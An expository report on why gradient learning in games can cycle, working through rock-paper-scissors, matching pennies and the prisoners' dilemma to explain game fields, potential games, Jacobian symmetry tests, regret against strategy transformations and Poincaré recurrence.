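# Why gradient learning in games can cycle, and what regret the players are left with

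## The game, the learners and the regret to be computed

Gradient learning in games is a model in which each player keeps shifting their strategy a little in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, taking the other players' current strategies as given. A single learner with a single payoff function cannot return to a point it has left, because its payoff rises for as long as it moves. Two or more players have different payoff functions, and each player's moves change the payoffs the others get from their strategies, so joint play can cycle forever.

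Much automated decision-making works this way. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies buyers who learn their bids by gradient steps, a setting close to online advertising, where bidding algorithms adjust to past results. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2020) fits several machine-learning methods into the same framework, including generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other.

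If play never settles, there is no final outcome by which to judge how well a player did, so it is natural to average over the whole run instead. Regret is one such average. It is the difference between what a player would have earned by changing their play according to some rule, with everyone else's play held fixed, and what the player actually earned. Real opponents would have reacted to the change, so regret does not predict what would have happened if the player had made it.

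### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to calculate by hand and shows all the behaviour this report examines. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The actions are ordered rock, scissors, paper, so each beats the next, and paper beats rock. The table gives player 1's payoff for each pair of actions.

| Player 1 plays | against rock | against scissors | against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
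| rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Call this grid of numbers the matrix M. Player 2 receives the negative of each entry.

Players may randomise by choosing a mixed strategy, which is a list of three probabilities, one for each action. For example, a player with the strategy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly. The probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the set of all mixed strategies forms a triangle. Its corners are the three pure actions and its centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This triangle is called a simplex, and a player with more than three actions has a simplex of higher dimension. Player 1's mixed strategy is denoted x₁, player 2's is x₂, and the pair is x. In any game, x₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except player i.

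The expected payoff weights each entry of M by the chance that the two players land on it:

u₁(x) = x₁ᵀMx₂

This is a sum of nine terms, each equal to (probability of player 1's action) × (probability of player 2's action) × (payoff). Because the game is symmetric, player 2's expected payoff has the same form, u₂(x) = x₂ᵀMx₁.

If player 2's strategy x₂ is fixed, the three entries of Mx₂ are the average payoffs that rock, scissors and paper would earn against it. Player 1's payoff is the inner product ⟨x₁, Mx₂⟩, which multiplies each of player 1's probabilities by the matching entry of Mx₂ and adds the results. The derivative of this payoff with respect to each probability is the matching entry, so the utility gradient, the direction in which player 1's payoff rises fastest, is Mx₂.

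Against an opponent at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the gradient is (0, −1/4, 1/4). The opponent plays rock most often, so the gradient moves probability from scissors to paper and leaves rock unchanged. The three entries sum to zero for every x₂ in this game, so the total probability stays at 1 as the player moves. In other games they may not, so the player first subtracts their average from each entry.

### Hills and whirlpools

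A vector field assigns an arrow to every point of a region. The standard example is the surface of a river. In LibreTexts' *Vector Fields*, each arrow shows the water's velocity at that point, and the river has a whirlpool in the rapids around a rock.

Arrows that point in the steepest uphill direction at each point of a hilly landscape, and are longer where the slope is steeper, form a gradient field, also called a conservative field. The height of the landscape is the field's potential function. Some fields, such as the whirlpool, have no potential function.

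What separates them is the line integral, which adds up how much a field helps or hinders a traveller along a path. At each instant, take the inner product of the field's arrow with the traveller's velocity. It is positive when the current is behind the traveller and negative when it is in the traveller's face. Then add these up over the journey:

∫ F · dr = ∫ ⟨F(r(t)), r′(t)⟩ dt

Here F is the field and r(t) is the traveller's position at time t. *Conservative Vector Fields*, by Strang and Herman, uses the chain rule to prove that the line integral of a gradient field is the height at the end minus the height at the start, whatever the route. In its example, the height is x² + 2y² and the gradient field is (2x, 4y). Walking straight from (0, 0) to (2, 2) gives a line integral of 12, which equals the height gained.

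A walker who goes round a hill and returns to the starting point has a total height change of zero, because the climbs and descents cancel. Round a whirlpool, the corresponding total is the line integral of the water's velocity, and it need not be zero. Suppose the water at the point (x, y) moves with velocity (−y, x), so that it turns anticlockwise about the origin, and a swimmer goes once anticlockwise round the circle of radius 1. The current has strength 1 and is directly behind the swimmer the whole way, so the line integral is the length of the circle, 2π. This field can't be the gradient of a height function, because the height would have to rise by 2π on the way round and still return to its starting value. The line integral round a closed path is called the circulation, and a gradient field has circulation zero round every closed path.

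### The field that moves the players

Put the players' utility gradients side by side and the result is a vector field on the set of joint strategies, the game field. In rock-paper-scissors its arrow at x is the pair (Mx₂, Mx₁). Under gradient dynamics the players follow it in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = Mx₂ and dx₂/dt = Mx₁

Suppose both players use the mixed strategy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Because the opponent plays rock half the time, each player shifts probability from scissors to paper. When a probability has reached zero and the gradient would push it lower, the player keeps only the part of the motion that stays inside the triangle.

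Actual algorithms move in discrete steps. Projected gradient ascent multiplies the utility gradient by a small step size and adds the result to the current strategy. If the new point is outside the triangle, the algorithm moves to the nearest point in it. From (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with step size 0.1, against an opponent at the same point, the next strategy is (0.5, 0.225, 0.275), which is inside the triangle and needs no projection.

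Mazumdar and colleagues define the same field for general games, but their players minimize costs instead of maximizing payoffs, which reverses the sign. Their central observation is that the joint motion need not follow the gradient of any single function, even though each player follows the gradient of their own cost. This allows periodic orbits, which cannot occur when the motion follows the gradient of one function.

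### What the player might have done instead

A strategy transformation is a rule φ that turns each mixed strategy into another one. For example, "always play paper" turns every strategy into the paper corner. The upgrade rule replaces every action with the action that beats it, so the weight on rock moves to paper, the weight on scissors to rock and the weight on paper to scissors. It takes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

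Both rules are linear. A linear strategy transformation has the form φ(x) = Px, where P is a matrix and each of its columns is a probability distribution, the mixture that replaces one action. For the upgrade rule, P has rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). For "always play paper", every column of P is (0, 0, 1).

The time-averaged regret of player i against φ, over a run of length T, is

Rᵢ(φ) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [uᵢ(φ(xᵢ(t)), x₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(x(t))] dt

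The integral becomes a sum when play happens in separate rounds. A positive value means the player would have done better by applying φ throughout.

This expression turns into something geometric with one observation. With the others' strategies frozen, player i's expected payoff is the inner product of their own strategy with their utility gradient, written ∇ᵢuᵢ(x), and the gradient does not depend on player i's own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors it is Mx₂, in which x₁ does not appear. The same gradient therefore prices both the strategy that player i played and the one that φ would have put in its place:

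uᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ) = ⟨φ(xᵢ), ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)⟩ and uᵢ(x) = ⟨xᵢ, ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)⟩

Subtracting and averaging gives

Rᵢ(φ) = average over time of ⟨φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ, ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)⟩

The vector φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ points from the player's strategy xᵢ to the strategy φ would have replaced it with. These vectors, taken at every point of the triangle, form a second vector field, the deviation field. For a linear rule it is (P − I)xᵢ, where I is the identity matrix. Regret grows while the angle between the deviation vector and the utility gradient is less than 90°, and shrinks while it is more than 90°.

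*Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) proves this identity for linear transformations. The proof uses only the linearity of the payoff in the player's own strategy, so it also covers curved transformations, such as the quadratic ones that Ahunbay and colleagues consider. When φ is linear, the deviation field is simple enough to examine through the entries of P. In games whose payoffs are themselves curved, the identity holds only approximately and only for small deviations. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2025) studies such small deviations along a vector field.

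Three rounds of play, picked by hand, show how the formula works. In each round both players use the same strategy, so each earns 0 on average. The gains are player 1's.

| Strategy of both players | Utility gradient | Gain from always playing paper | Gain from the upgrade rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), leaning to rock | (0, −1/4, 1/4) | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), leaning to paper | (−1/4, 1/4, 0) | 0 | 1/16 |
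| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), leaning to scissors | (1/4, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 1/16 |

In the first row, for instance, the upgrade rule gives the deviation arrow (−1/4, 0, 1/4), and its inner product with the gradient is 1/16. Over the three rounds, the regret against every fixed strategy, including "always play paper", averages to zero, because the opponent's three strategies average to the centre of the triangle, where no action has an edge. The upgrade rule, by contrast, would have gained 1/16 in every round. It succeeds because the players lean the same way in the same round, so player 1's strategy gives information about player 2's that a fixed strategy cannot use.

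Regret has different names depending on which rules are allowed. External regret allows only constant rules, so it compares a player with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) describes this comparison as often inadequate in complex, changing environments. Linear swap regret is the largest regret against any linear transformation, so it is never smaller than external regret. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) defines it with affine maps, which may add a constant vector to Px. On the triangle this makes no difference, because the coordinates sum to 1 and a matrix with the constant vector in every column has the same effect. Φ-regret is the general term, used in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) and most of the technical literature, for regret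 against the best transformation in a chosen set Φ.

### Two fields and two questions

Whether play cycles depends on the game field, which uses the payoffs to assign a vector to each joint strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's strategies form a triangle, so the set of joint strategies has four dimensions. Players who follow the field always move in the direction of its vectors. If they return to their starting point, the circulation around their path is positive, so the game field cannot be a gradient.

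The deviation field helps determine which regrets vanish as play goes on. It is defined on one player's triangle and does not depend on the payoffs, so the upgrade rule has the same deviation field in every game with three actions. At each point the player passes through, the field gives a move the player did not make. If the field is a gradient, the regret of a player who follows gradient dynamics in the interior of the triangle shrinks to zero, for much the same reason that a walker who returns to the starting point is back at the same height. If it is not a gradient, the regret on a cycle can stay positive, but does not have to.

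Knowing that the game field is not a gradient does not tell us whether the deviation field is one. The two fields are easy to confuse because the same condition, not being a gradient, matters for both, and because both appear in the regret formula. The game field appears there twice, since it gives the utility gradient in the inner product and also determines the path over which the average is taken. In rock-paper-scissors, the deviation field for "always play paper" points towards the paper corner everywhere and is the gradient of −½‖x − paper‖², where ‖x − paper‖ is the distance to the corner. The deviation field for the upgrade rule slants round the centre as it points inwards, and it is not the gradient of any function. A player can therefore go round a single cycle with no lasting regret against the first rule and a lasting regret against the second.

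## Testing whether a game's gradient field is conservative

Derivatives give a finite test of whether a game's gradient field F is conservative, which avoids checking for zero circulation around infinitely many closed paths. F has one entry for each coordinate of the joint strategy, and its Jacobian J has ∂Fⱼ/∂xₖ in row j and column k. If F is the gradient of a potential function φ, that entry is the second derivative of φ in xⱼ and xₖ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so J must be symmetric, and one unequal pair ∂Fⱼ/∂xₖ ≠ ∂Fₖ/∂xⱼ rules out a potential.

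The diagonal blocks of the Jacobian J hold the second derivatives of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own strategy, so they are always symmetric. Testing whether J is symmetric therefore only requires comparing how player 2's move changes player 1's utility gradient with how player 1's move changes player 2's.

Player 1 chooses a real number x, and player 2 chooses a real number y. If both earn xy, the field is (y, x), J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the potential is xy. If player 1 earns xy and player 2 earns −xy, the field is (y, −x) and J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This J is antisymmetric, meaning its transpose is its negative. The field is the whirlpool from the previous section, turning clockwise, and its clockwise circulation around the unit circle is 2π.

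The circulation, or line integral, anticlockwise around a small rectangle in the (x, y) plane is approximately the rectangle's area times the difference between the two entries, ∂F₂/∂x − ∂F₁/∂y. In the zero-sum example this difference is −2 everywhere, so the anticlockwise circulation around the unit circle, which encloses an area of π, is −2π.

### Why symmetry is enough

Symmetry also guarantees a potential, provided the strategy set is convex, so that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Fix a point a in the set and define φ(x) as the line integral of F along the segment from a to x:

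φ(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨F(a + s(x − a)), x − a⟩ ds

Differentiating with respect to xₖ gives

∂φ/∂xₖ = ∫₀¹ [Fₖ + s Σⱼ (xⱼ − aⱼ) ∂Fⱼ/∂xₖ] ds

with F and its derivatives taken at a + s(x − a). Symmetry allows us to replace ∂Fⱼ/∂xₖ by ∂Fₖ/∂xⱼ. The bracket is then the derivative of sFₖ(a + s(x − a)) with respect to s, so the integral equals Fₖ(x), and F is the gradient of φ. For the field (y, x), starting from the origin, the recipe gives ∫₀¹ 2sxy ds = xy.

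On a set with holes, a field can have a symmetric Jacobian without being conservative. For example, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²), defined on the plane without the origin, has a symmetric Jacobian at every point, but its circulation around the origin is 2π. This cannot happen on sets of mixed strategies, because they are convex.

### Directions the players can take

In a prisoners' dilemma, suppose both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Let A hold player 1's payoffs and B player 2's, with player 1 choosing the row and cooperation listed first. Then A has rows (3, 0) and (5, 1), and B has rows (3, 5) and (0, 1). If the players use mixed strategies x₁ and x₂, their expected payoffs are u₁ = x₁ᵀAx₂ and u₂ = x₁ᵀBx₂, and the game field is (Ax₂, Bᵀx₁). Its Jacobian J is symmetric only if A = B, so J is not symmetric here.

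The game still has a potential function. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. A function equal to 0 when both cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both defect increases by the same amount as the player's payoff in each case.

The mismatch arises because J includes derivatives in directions no player can take, such as raising the probability of cooperating without lowering that of defecting. *Large Population Potential Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a condition that leaves these directions out. It requires zᵀJw = wᵀJz only for vectors z and w whose entries sum to zero for each player. This can be checked by subtracting the average from every row and every column within each block of J and testing whether the result is symmetric. In a two-player game, A − B must become zero after the subtraction, as it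 does in the prisoners' dilemma, where A − B has rows (0, −5) and (5, 0).

Rock-paper-scissors also fails the corrected test. It has A = M and B = −M, so the difference is 2M. The rows and columns of M sum to zero, so the averaging leaves this difference unchanged. J is antisymmetric, as it was for the field (y, −x).

If both players start from the same strategy, they stay together, and the motion reduces to dx/dt = Mx on a single triangle. For this case, Sandholm derives a sum to check for every three actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the sum adds the change in rock's payoff when weight moves from paper to scissors, the change in scissors' payoff when weight moves from rock to paper, and the change in paper's payoff when weight moves from scissors to rock. The field has a potential only if the sum is zero, but each term is 2, so the sum is 6. With only two actions, a shared strategy moves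 along a line and the field always has a potential, but when two players move separately, the field can lack one even with two actions each.

### Four steps round a loop

Games with finitely many actions can be tested without derivatives. Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved that such a game has a potential exactly when the gains of the players who move sum to zero around every loop of four unilateral changes. In each loop, two players take turns switching actions and then switching back, while everyone else's actions stay fixed.

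In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| Change | Who moves | Mover's payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (heads, heads) to (heads, tails) | player 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| (heads, tails) to (tails, tails) | player 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| (tails, tails) to (tails, heads) | player 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| (tails, heads) to (heads, heads) | player 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |

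The gains sum to 8. In a common-interest game, both players share one payoff and each gain is a change in that payoff, so the gains around any loop sum to 0.

The total gain of 8 around the loop is the circulation of the game field. Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of heads, so that joint strategies fill a unit square and the loop runs along its four sides. On each side only one player moves, and that player's payoff is linear in their own strategy, so the line integral of the game field along the side equals the player's gain. The Jacobian gives the same total because its off-diagonal entries, 4 and −4, differ by 8 and the square has area 1.

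A single loop whose gains sum to zero does not show that the field is conservative. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players switch between rock and scissors, the gains cancel because rock is the better of the two whatever the other player does. But if player 1 switches between rock and scissors while player 2 switches between scissors and paper, the loop from (rock, scissors) through (rock, paper), (scissors, paper) and (scissors, scissors) back to the start has gains of 2, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 6. With three actions each, there are nine such loops, and if four suitably chosen ones sum to zero, so do the other five.

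### What an asymmetric Jacobian leaves open

Suppose player 1 chooses x and earns xy, while player 2 chooses y and earns 2xy. The gradient field is (y, 2x), its Jacobian J has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and its circulation around the unit circle is π. The field is therefore not conservative, even though any change that raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. If player 2 moves at half speed, the field becomes (y, x), the gradient of xy. Cycles are impossible even at the original speeds, because xy increases at the rate y² + 2x², which is positive everywhere except at the origin.

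If the Jacobian J is asymmetric, the next step is therefore to check whether multiplying each player's gradient by its own positive weight can make J symmetric. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the existence of such weights as the classical definition of a potential game and reserves the term "exact" for games where every weight is 1. The potential games in this report are exact unless the text says "weighted". In the four-step test, the weights multiply the movers' gains. They must be positive because a negative weight would reverse a player's direction, so no rescaling works for the payoffs xy and −xy. Unequal learning rates produce the same kind of asymmetry. For example, two players who share the payoff xy move along (y, 2x) if player 2 learns twice as fast.

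In the other misleading case no weights help, and play settles anyway. Let u₁ = −x²/2 + xy and u₂ = −y²/2 − xy. The field is (−x + y, −x − y), with J given by the rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its circulation round the unit circle is again 2π clockwise. However, half the squared distance to the origin changes at the rate

x(−x + y) + y(−x − y) = −(x² + y²)

so the distance shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. The players spiral into the equilibrium at the origin, and each full turn brings them about 535 times closer.

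The eigenvalues of J are −1 ± i. Both have negative real parts, which is enough for the fixed point to attract nearby play. Mazumdar and colleagues use the same condition, with the sign reversed because they work with costs. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) proves that a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game attracts nearby gradient play, for any ratio of learning rates, if each player's payoff curves strictly downwards in their own strategy there. This result covers the example, because adding y²/2 to player 1's payoff and x²/2 to player 2's makes the payoffs sum to zero without changing either player's gradient.

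At an interior equilibrium of a finite game, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J cannot all have negative real parts. Each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy, so the diagonal blocks of J are zero and the eigenvalues sum to zero.

Gradient learning may not reach an equilibrium even when the field is conservative. If both players earn xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by moving alone. But from (0.1, 0.1), gradient learning moves away from the origin along the diagonal, and the common payoff rises.

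### Shared interest and conflict

The spiral combines a pull towards the origin with a rotation round it. Letcher and colleagues separate these two kinds of motion for any game with smooth payoffs by writing J = S + R, where S = ½(J + Jᵀ) is symmetric and R = ½(J − Jᵀ) is antisymmetric. In the spiralling game, S has rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and R is the Jacobian of (y, −x). Since wᵀRw = 0 for every vector w, only S can change the distance to a fixed point at first order. Letcher and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian if S is zero everywhere, after the energy-conserving equations of classical mechanics, and prove that the length of such a game field's vector stays constant along play. In the game with payoffs xy and −xy, that length is the distance from the origin.

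For a two-player bilinear game, the split applies directly to the payoffs. Let C = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2. Player 1's payoffs are C + Z and player 2's are C − Z, so C is a common-interest game and Z is a zero-sum game. C determines the blocks of S, and Z determines the blocks of R. With curved payoffs, J can vary from point to point, and the symmetric parts at different points may not form the Jacobian of any single field.

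A zero-sum game can still have a conservative gradient field. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which player 1 pays a cost of x² + y² and player 2 a cost of −(x² + y²). Neither player's move affects the other's gradient, and the game has the potential function x² − y². The zero-sum part of the prisoners' dilemma, Z, is also conservative. It has rows (0, −2.5) and (2.5, 0). In Z, each player gains 2.5 by defecting whatever the other does, and a gain that doesn't depend on the opponent cannot produce circulation.

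Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split a finite game into three parts. They draw a graph with a point for every combination of actions and a line between any two combinations that differ in one player's action, and they label each line with that player's gain from switching. They then find the function on the points whose differences along the lines best fit those labels by least squares. These differences make up the potential part of the game. Subtracting them from the labels leaves the harmonic part, in which the gains from all possible single switches at any point sum to zero. The third, nonstrategic part holds payoffs that depend only on the other players' actions and so don't affect anyone's choice.

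Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic. At (rock, scissors), for example, player 1's two switches gain −1 and −2 and player 2's gain 1 and 2, so the four gains sum to zero. The harmonic part of the prisoners' dilemma is zero because Candogan and colleagues' formula for two players includes a correction that moves unconditional gains like the 2.5 into the potential part. A two-player game with three actions each has 18 payoffs, and the corresponding 18 dimensions split into 8 for the potential part, 6 for the nonstrategic part and 4 for the harmonic part, which is also the number of loops that had to be checked in rock-paper-scissors.

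Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, define a game's potentialness as the size of its potential part divided by the sum of the sizes of its potential and harmonic parts. This score is 0 for matching pennies, 1 for the prisoners' dilemma and 0.36 for Shapley's three-action game, on which their learning algorithm does not converge. They also generated a million games of each size with random payoffs and ran the algorithm, a discrete algorithm related to the exponential weights rule described below, on samples of them. Play rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and mostly converged when it was above 0.6. The score was very low for all-pay auctions, where learning failed to converge, and much higher for first-price and second-price auctions, where it converged.

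The score is a statistical predictor, and it has the same weakness as the unweighted test. Suppose two players each earn 1 for choosing the same action and −1 otherwise, and then player 2's payoffs are doubled. Halving them again would restore an exact potential, but the potential part now has a gain of 3 on every line of the graph and the harmonic part a gain of 1, so the score is 0.75. If player 2's payoffs grow further, the score falls towards 0.5, although both players still rank the outcomes the same way. In the auction experiments, convergence began when a strict equilibrium in pure actions appeared, which happened at a different score in each game. It is therefore hard to say how much the score adds to knowing whether such an equilibrium exists.

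### Exponential weights and a different ruler

Many learners do not follow the plain utility gradient. Under exponential weights, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoff. In continuous time, the probability xₐ of action a then changes at the rate

dxₐ/dt = xₐ (payoff of a − average payoff)

The plain Jacobian test gives the wrong answer for this motion even when there is only one learner. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) shows this with a single player who has two actions, worth 0 and 1, and partial derivatives that disagree. That disagreement disappears on the strategy set itself, because two actions leave only one line to move along, but with a third action it can remain. With payoffs 0, 0 and 1, the motion is (−x₁x₃, −x₂x₃, x₃(1 − x₃)), and Sandholm's three-action sum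 is x₁ − x₂, which is generally nonzero. Yet the player's payoff x₃ rises throughout and serves as a potential.

Legacci and colleagues resolve this by changing how they measure the length of a step. The steepest direction is the one that gives the greatest rise for a step of given length, so it depends on how length is measured. They use the Shahshahani metric, which replaces the ordinary inner product of two steps z and w with Σₐ zₐwₐ/xₐ. This makes a small change in a probability close to zero count as a long step. Under this metric, exponential weights follows each player's steepest ascent exactly, and in a potential game the joint motion is the gradient of the potential.

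The field (y, 2x) is a simpler case of this, because it is the gradient of xy when player 2's coordinate has half weight in the inner product. The four-step test only adds up payoffs and does not use lengths, so whether a finite game has a potential does not depend on how its players learn.

Legacci and colleagues prove that a finite game is harmonic exactly when exponential weights is incompressible in the new metric, meaning that any region of starting points keeps its volume in that metric during play. From this they derive that almost every run of play in a harmonic game returns arbitrarily close to where it began. Ordinary volume would not distinguish harmonic games under plain gradient dynamics, because the diagonal blocks of J are zero in every finite game. Away from the edges of the strategy set, the motion therefore preserves ordinary volume in potential games as well.

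## Finding out whether play cycles

Play cannot cycle if the Jacobian is symmetric, because the game then has a potential. An asymmetric Jacobian does not by itself determine whether play cycles, so one has to solve for the motion or find a quantity that the motion keeps constant.

### Why a potential rules out cycles

Suppose the game field is the gradient of a function V, and the players follow it. By the chain rule, V changes along play at the rate

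dV/dt = ⟨∇V(x), dx/dt⟩ = ‖dx/dt‖²

The right-hand side is the squared speed of joint play, so V rises whenever any player moves and never falls. Once play has left its starting point, it cannot return, because V would have to fall back to its starting value. It cannot come arbitrarily close either, because V has already risen above the values it takes near that point.

At the edge of the strategy set, each player drops the part of the gradient that points outwards. The dropped part is perpendicular to the motion that remains, so the formula still holds. In a weighted potential game, each player's squared speed is multiplied by that player's positive weight in the sum. Under exponential weights, V rises at a rate equal to the sum, over the players, of the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions.

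In the prisoners' dilemma of the previous section, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. The potential is V = 3 − p − q − pq, which rises from any starting point until both players defect.

In a game without a potential, the circulation of the game field around a cycle is the players' squared speed integrated over the time of one lap, so it is larger when they move faster.

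### Solving rock-paper-scissors

If both players start from the same mixture, they stay together and follow dx/dt = Mx. Let c = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) be the centre of the triangle and z = x − c the displacement from it. Since Mc = 0, the displacement obeys dz/dt = Mz. M is antisymmetric, so zᵀMz = 0 and

d‖z‖²/dt = 2zᵀMz = 0

The distance from the centre never changes. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this is the same as saying that the sum of their squares never changes.

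Applying M twice to a vector whose entries sum to zero multiplies it by −3, which gives d²z/dt² = −3z. This is the equation of an oscillation with angular speed √3, and its solution is

z(t) = z(0) cos(√3 t) + (1/√3) Mz(0) sin(√3 t)

The two vectors on the right, z(0) and (1/√3)Mz(0), are perpendicular and equally long, so play moves in a circle. Each lap takes 2π/√3 ≈ 3.63, whatever the radius, because the players move proportionally faster when they are further out.

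Starting from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the formula gives

- rock: 1/3 + (1/6) cos(√3 t)
- scissors: 1/3 + (1/6) cos(√3 t + 2π/3)
- paper: 1/3 + (1/6) cos(√3 t − 2π/3)

The circle's radius is 1/√24 ≈ 0.204. The players lean to rock, then to paper a third of a lap later, then to scissors, and then to rock again. These three points on the circle are the rounds whose regret the first section worked out by hand. The circulation of the game field around the circle, counting both players, is about 0.91.

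On a circle of radius ε, each probability varies between 1/3 − ε√(2/3) and 1/3 + ε√(2/3), so the circle fits inside the triangle when ε is at most 1/√6 ≈ 0.408. The largest such circle touches the middle of each side and encloses about 60% of the triangle's area. Players who start outside it run into an edge.

Players who start from different mixtures cycle too. If z₁ and z₂ are their displacements from the centre, then dz₁/dt = Mz₂ and dz₂/dt = Mz₁. The average of z₁ and z₂ rotates around the centre at angular speed √3, and half their difference rotates the opposite way at the same speed. Each player traces an ellipse, with the same period of 3.63 as before. If player 2 starts at the centre and player 1 does not, the ellipses flatten into perpendicular line segments, and each player is at the centre when the other is furthest from it. The conserved quantity is now ‖z₁‖² + ‖z₂‖², and each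 player's own distance from the centre can vary.

Learners who use exponential weights also cycle in this game, but the product of their three probabilities stays constant. Their paths are nearly circular near the centre, where a lap takes three times as long as it does under gradient learning, and look like rounded triangles further out. They never reach an edge, because the product is zero there.

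### Two players with two actions each

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out every case of gradient learning in games of this size. Let α and β be the probabilities with which the two players choose their first action. Player 1's gradient in α is a straight-line function of β with slope u, and player 2's gradient in β is a straight-line function of α with slope u′. If r₁₁, r₁₂, r₂₁ and r₂₂ are player 1's payoffs, then u = r₁₁ + r₂₂ − r₁₂ − r₂₁, and u′ is the same combination of player 2's payoffs. When neither slope is zero, both gradients vanish at exactly one point (α\*, β\*), the centre, and

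dα/dt = u(β − β\*) and dβ/dt = u′(α − α\*)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²α/dt² = uu′(α − α\*), so the sign of uu′ determines the shape of the motion.

Whether play cycles depends on u and u′, the two off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian. If uu′ is negative, play follows ellipses round the centre and conserves |u′|(α − α\*)² + |u|(β − β\*)². In matching pennies, u = 4 and u′ = −4, so the ellipses are circles round (1/2, 1/2) with period π/2. If uu′ is positive, as in the prisoners' dilemma, where u = u′ = −1, almost every path moves away from the centre until the edges of the unit square stop it. If u or u′ is zero, one player's gradient is constant, and play also ends on the boundary.

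A negative product produces a cycle only if the centre lies inside the square. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies receives an extra 5 for showing heads. The bonus does not depend on what player 2 does, so u, u′ and the circulation round the edge of the square stay the same. But the centre moves outside the square, so player 1 settles on heads and player 2 on tails.

If the centre lies inside the square, any ellipse that fits in the square is a cycle. A path that starts further out hits an edge, slides along it, and ends on the largest ellipse that fits. The centre is a Nash equilibrium, and the average payoffs along any of these ellipses equal the payoffs there, because the sines and cosines in the solution average to zero and so does their product. Singh and colleagues prove that average payoffs approach those of some Nash equilibrium in every two-by-two game, whether or not play settles.

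### Returning without repeating

With more than two actions, play often goes on forever without closing a loop. Suppose each player names 1, 2 or 3, and if the numbers match, player 2 pays player 1 that amount. In equilibrium both players use the probabilities (6/11, 3/11, 2/11). Near this point gradient play combines two oscillations, with angular speeds 2 + 1/√3 and 2 − 1/√3. Their ratio is irrational, so a path with both oscillations never returns exactly to its start, though it repeatedly comes as close as one likes.

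This property is called Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who proved it in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved it for two-player zero-sum games that have an interior equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions. Each learner in their model keeps a score for each action, which is the total that action would have earned so far, and plays the mixture that maximises total payoff minus a penalty. A penalty of half the squared length of the strategy reproduces gradient dynamics as long as every action keeps positive probability. An entropy penalty gives exponential weights. The two players may use different penalties.

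The proof combines two facts about the scores. A player's scores change at rates that depend only on the opponent's strategy, so the motion preserves volume when the differences between scores serve as coordinates. The differences also stay bounded, because the motion conserves an energy. For gradient play away from the edges, this energy is half the squared distance to the equilibrium, up to a constant. In general its rate of change is

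[u₁(x) − u₁(x₁\*, x₂)] + [u₂(x) − u₂(x₁, x₂\*)]

where x\* is the equilibrium. The terms u₁(x) and u₂(x) cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two cancel because each equilibrium strategy earns the same amount against everything the opponent can do.

The motion carries a small region of starting points to a new image after each unit of time. These images all have the same volume and lie in a bounded space, so two of them must overlap. Running time backwards from that overlap shows that some later image overlaps the original region. This is the core of Poincaré's argument, which requires both preserved volume and a bounded space. When two players share the payoff xy, their motion (y, x) preserves area but is unbounded, and no starting point except the origin returns.

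For gradient learners, the theorem applies only to paths that stay in the interior of the strategy set. At an edge, the learners in the proof keep lowering the score of an action they have stopped using, and they use it again only when its score has recovered. Gradient learners keep no score for unused actions. In matching pennies, the score-keeping learner returns close to its starting point from almost anywhere, but a gradient learner that starts near a corner ends up on the inscribed circle and never returns to the corner.

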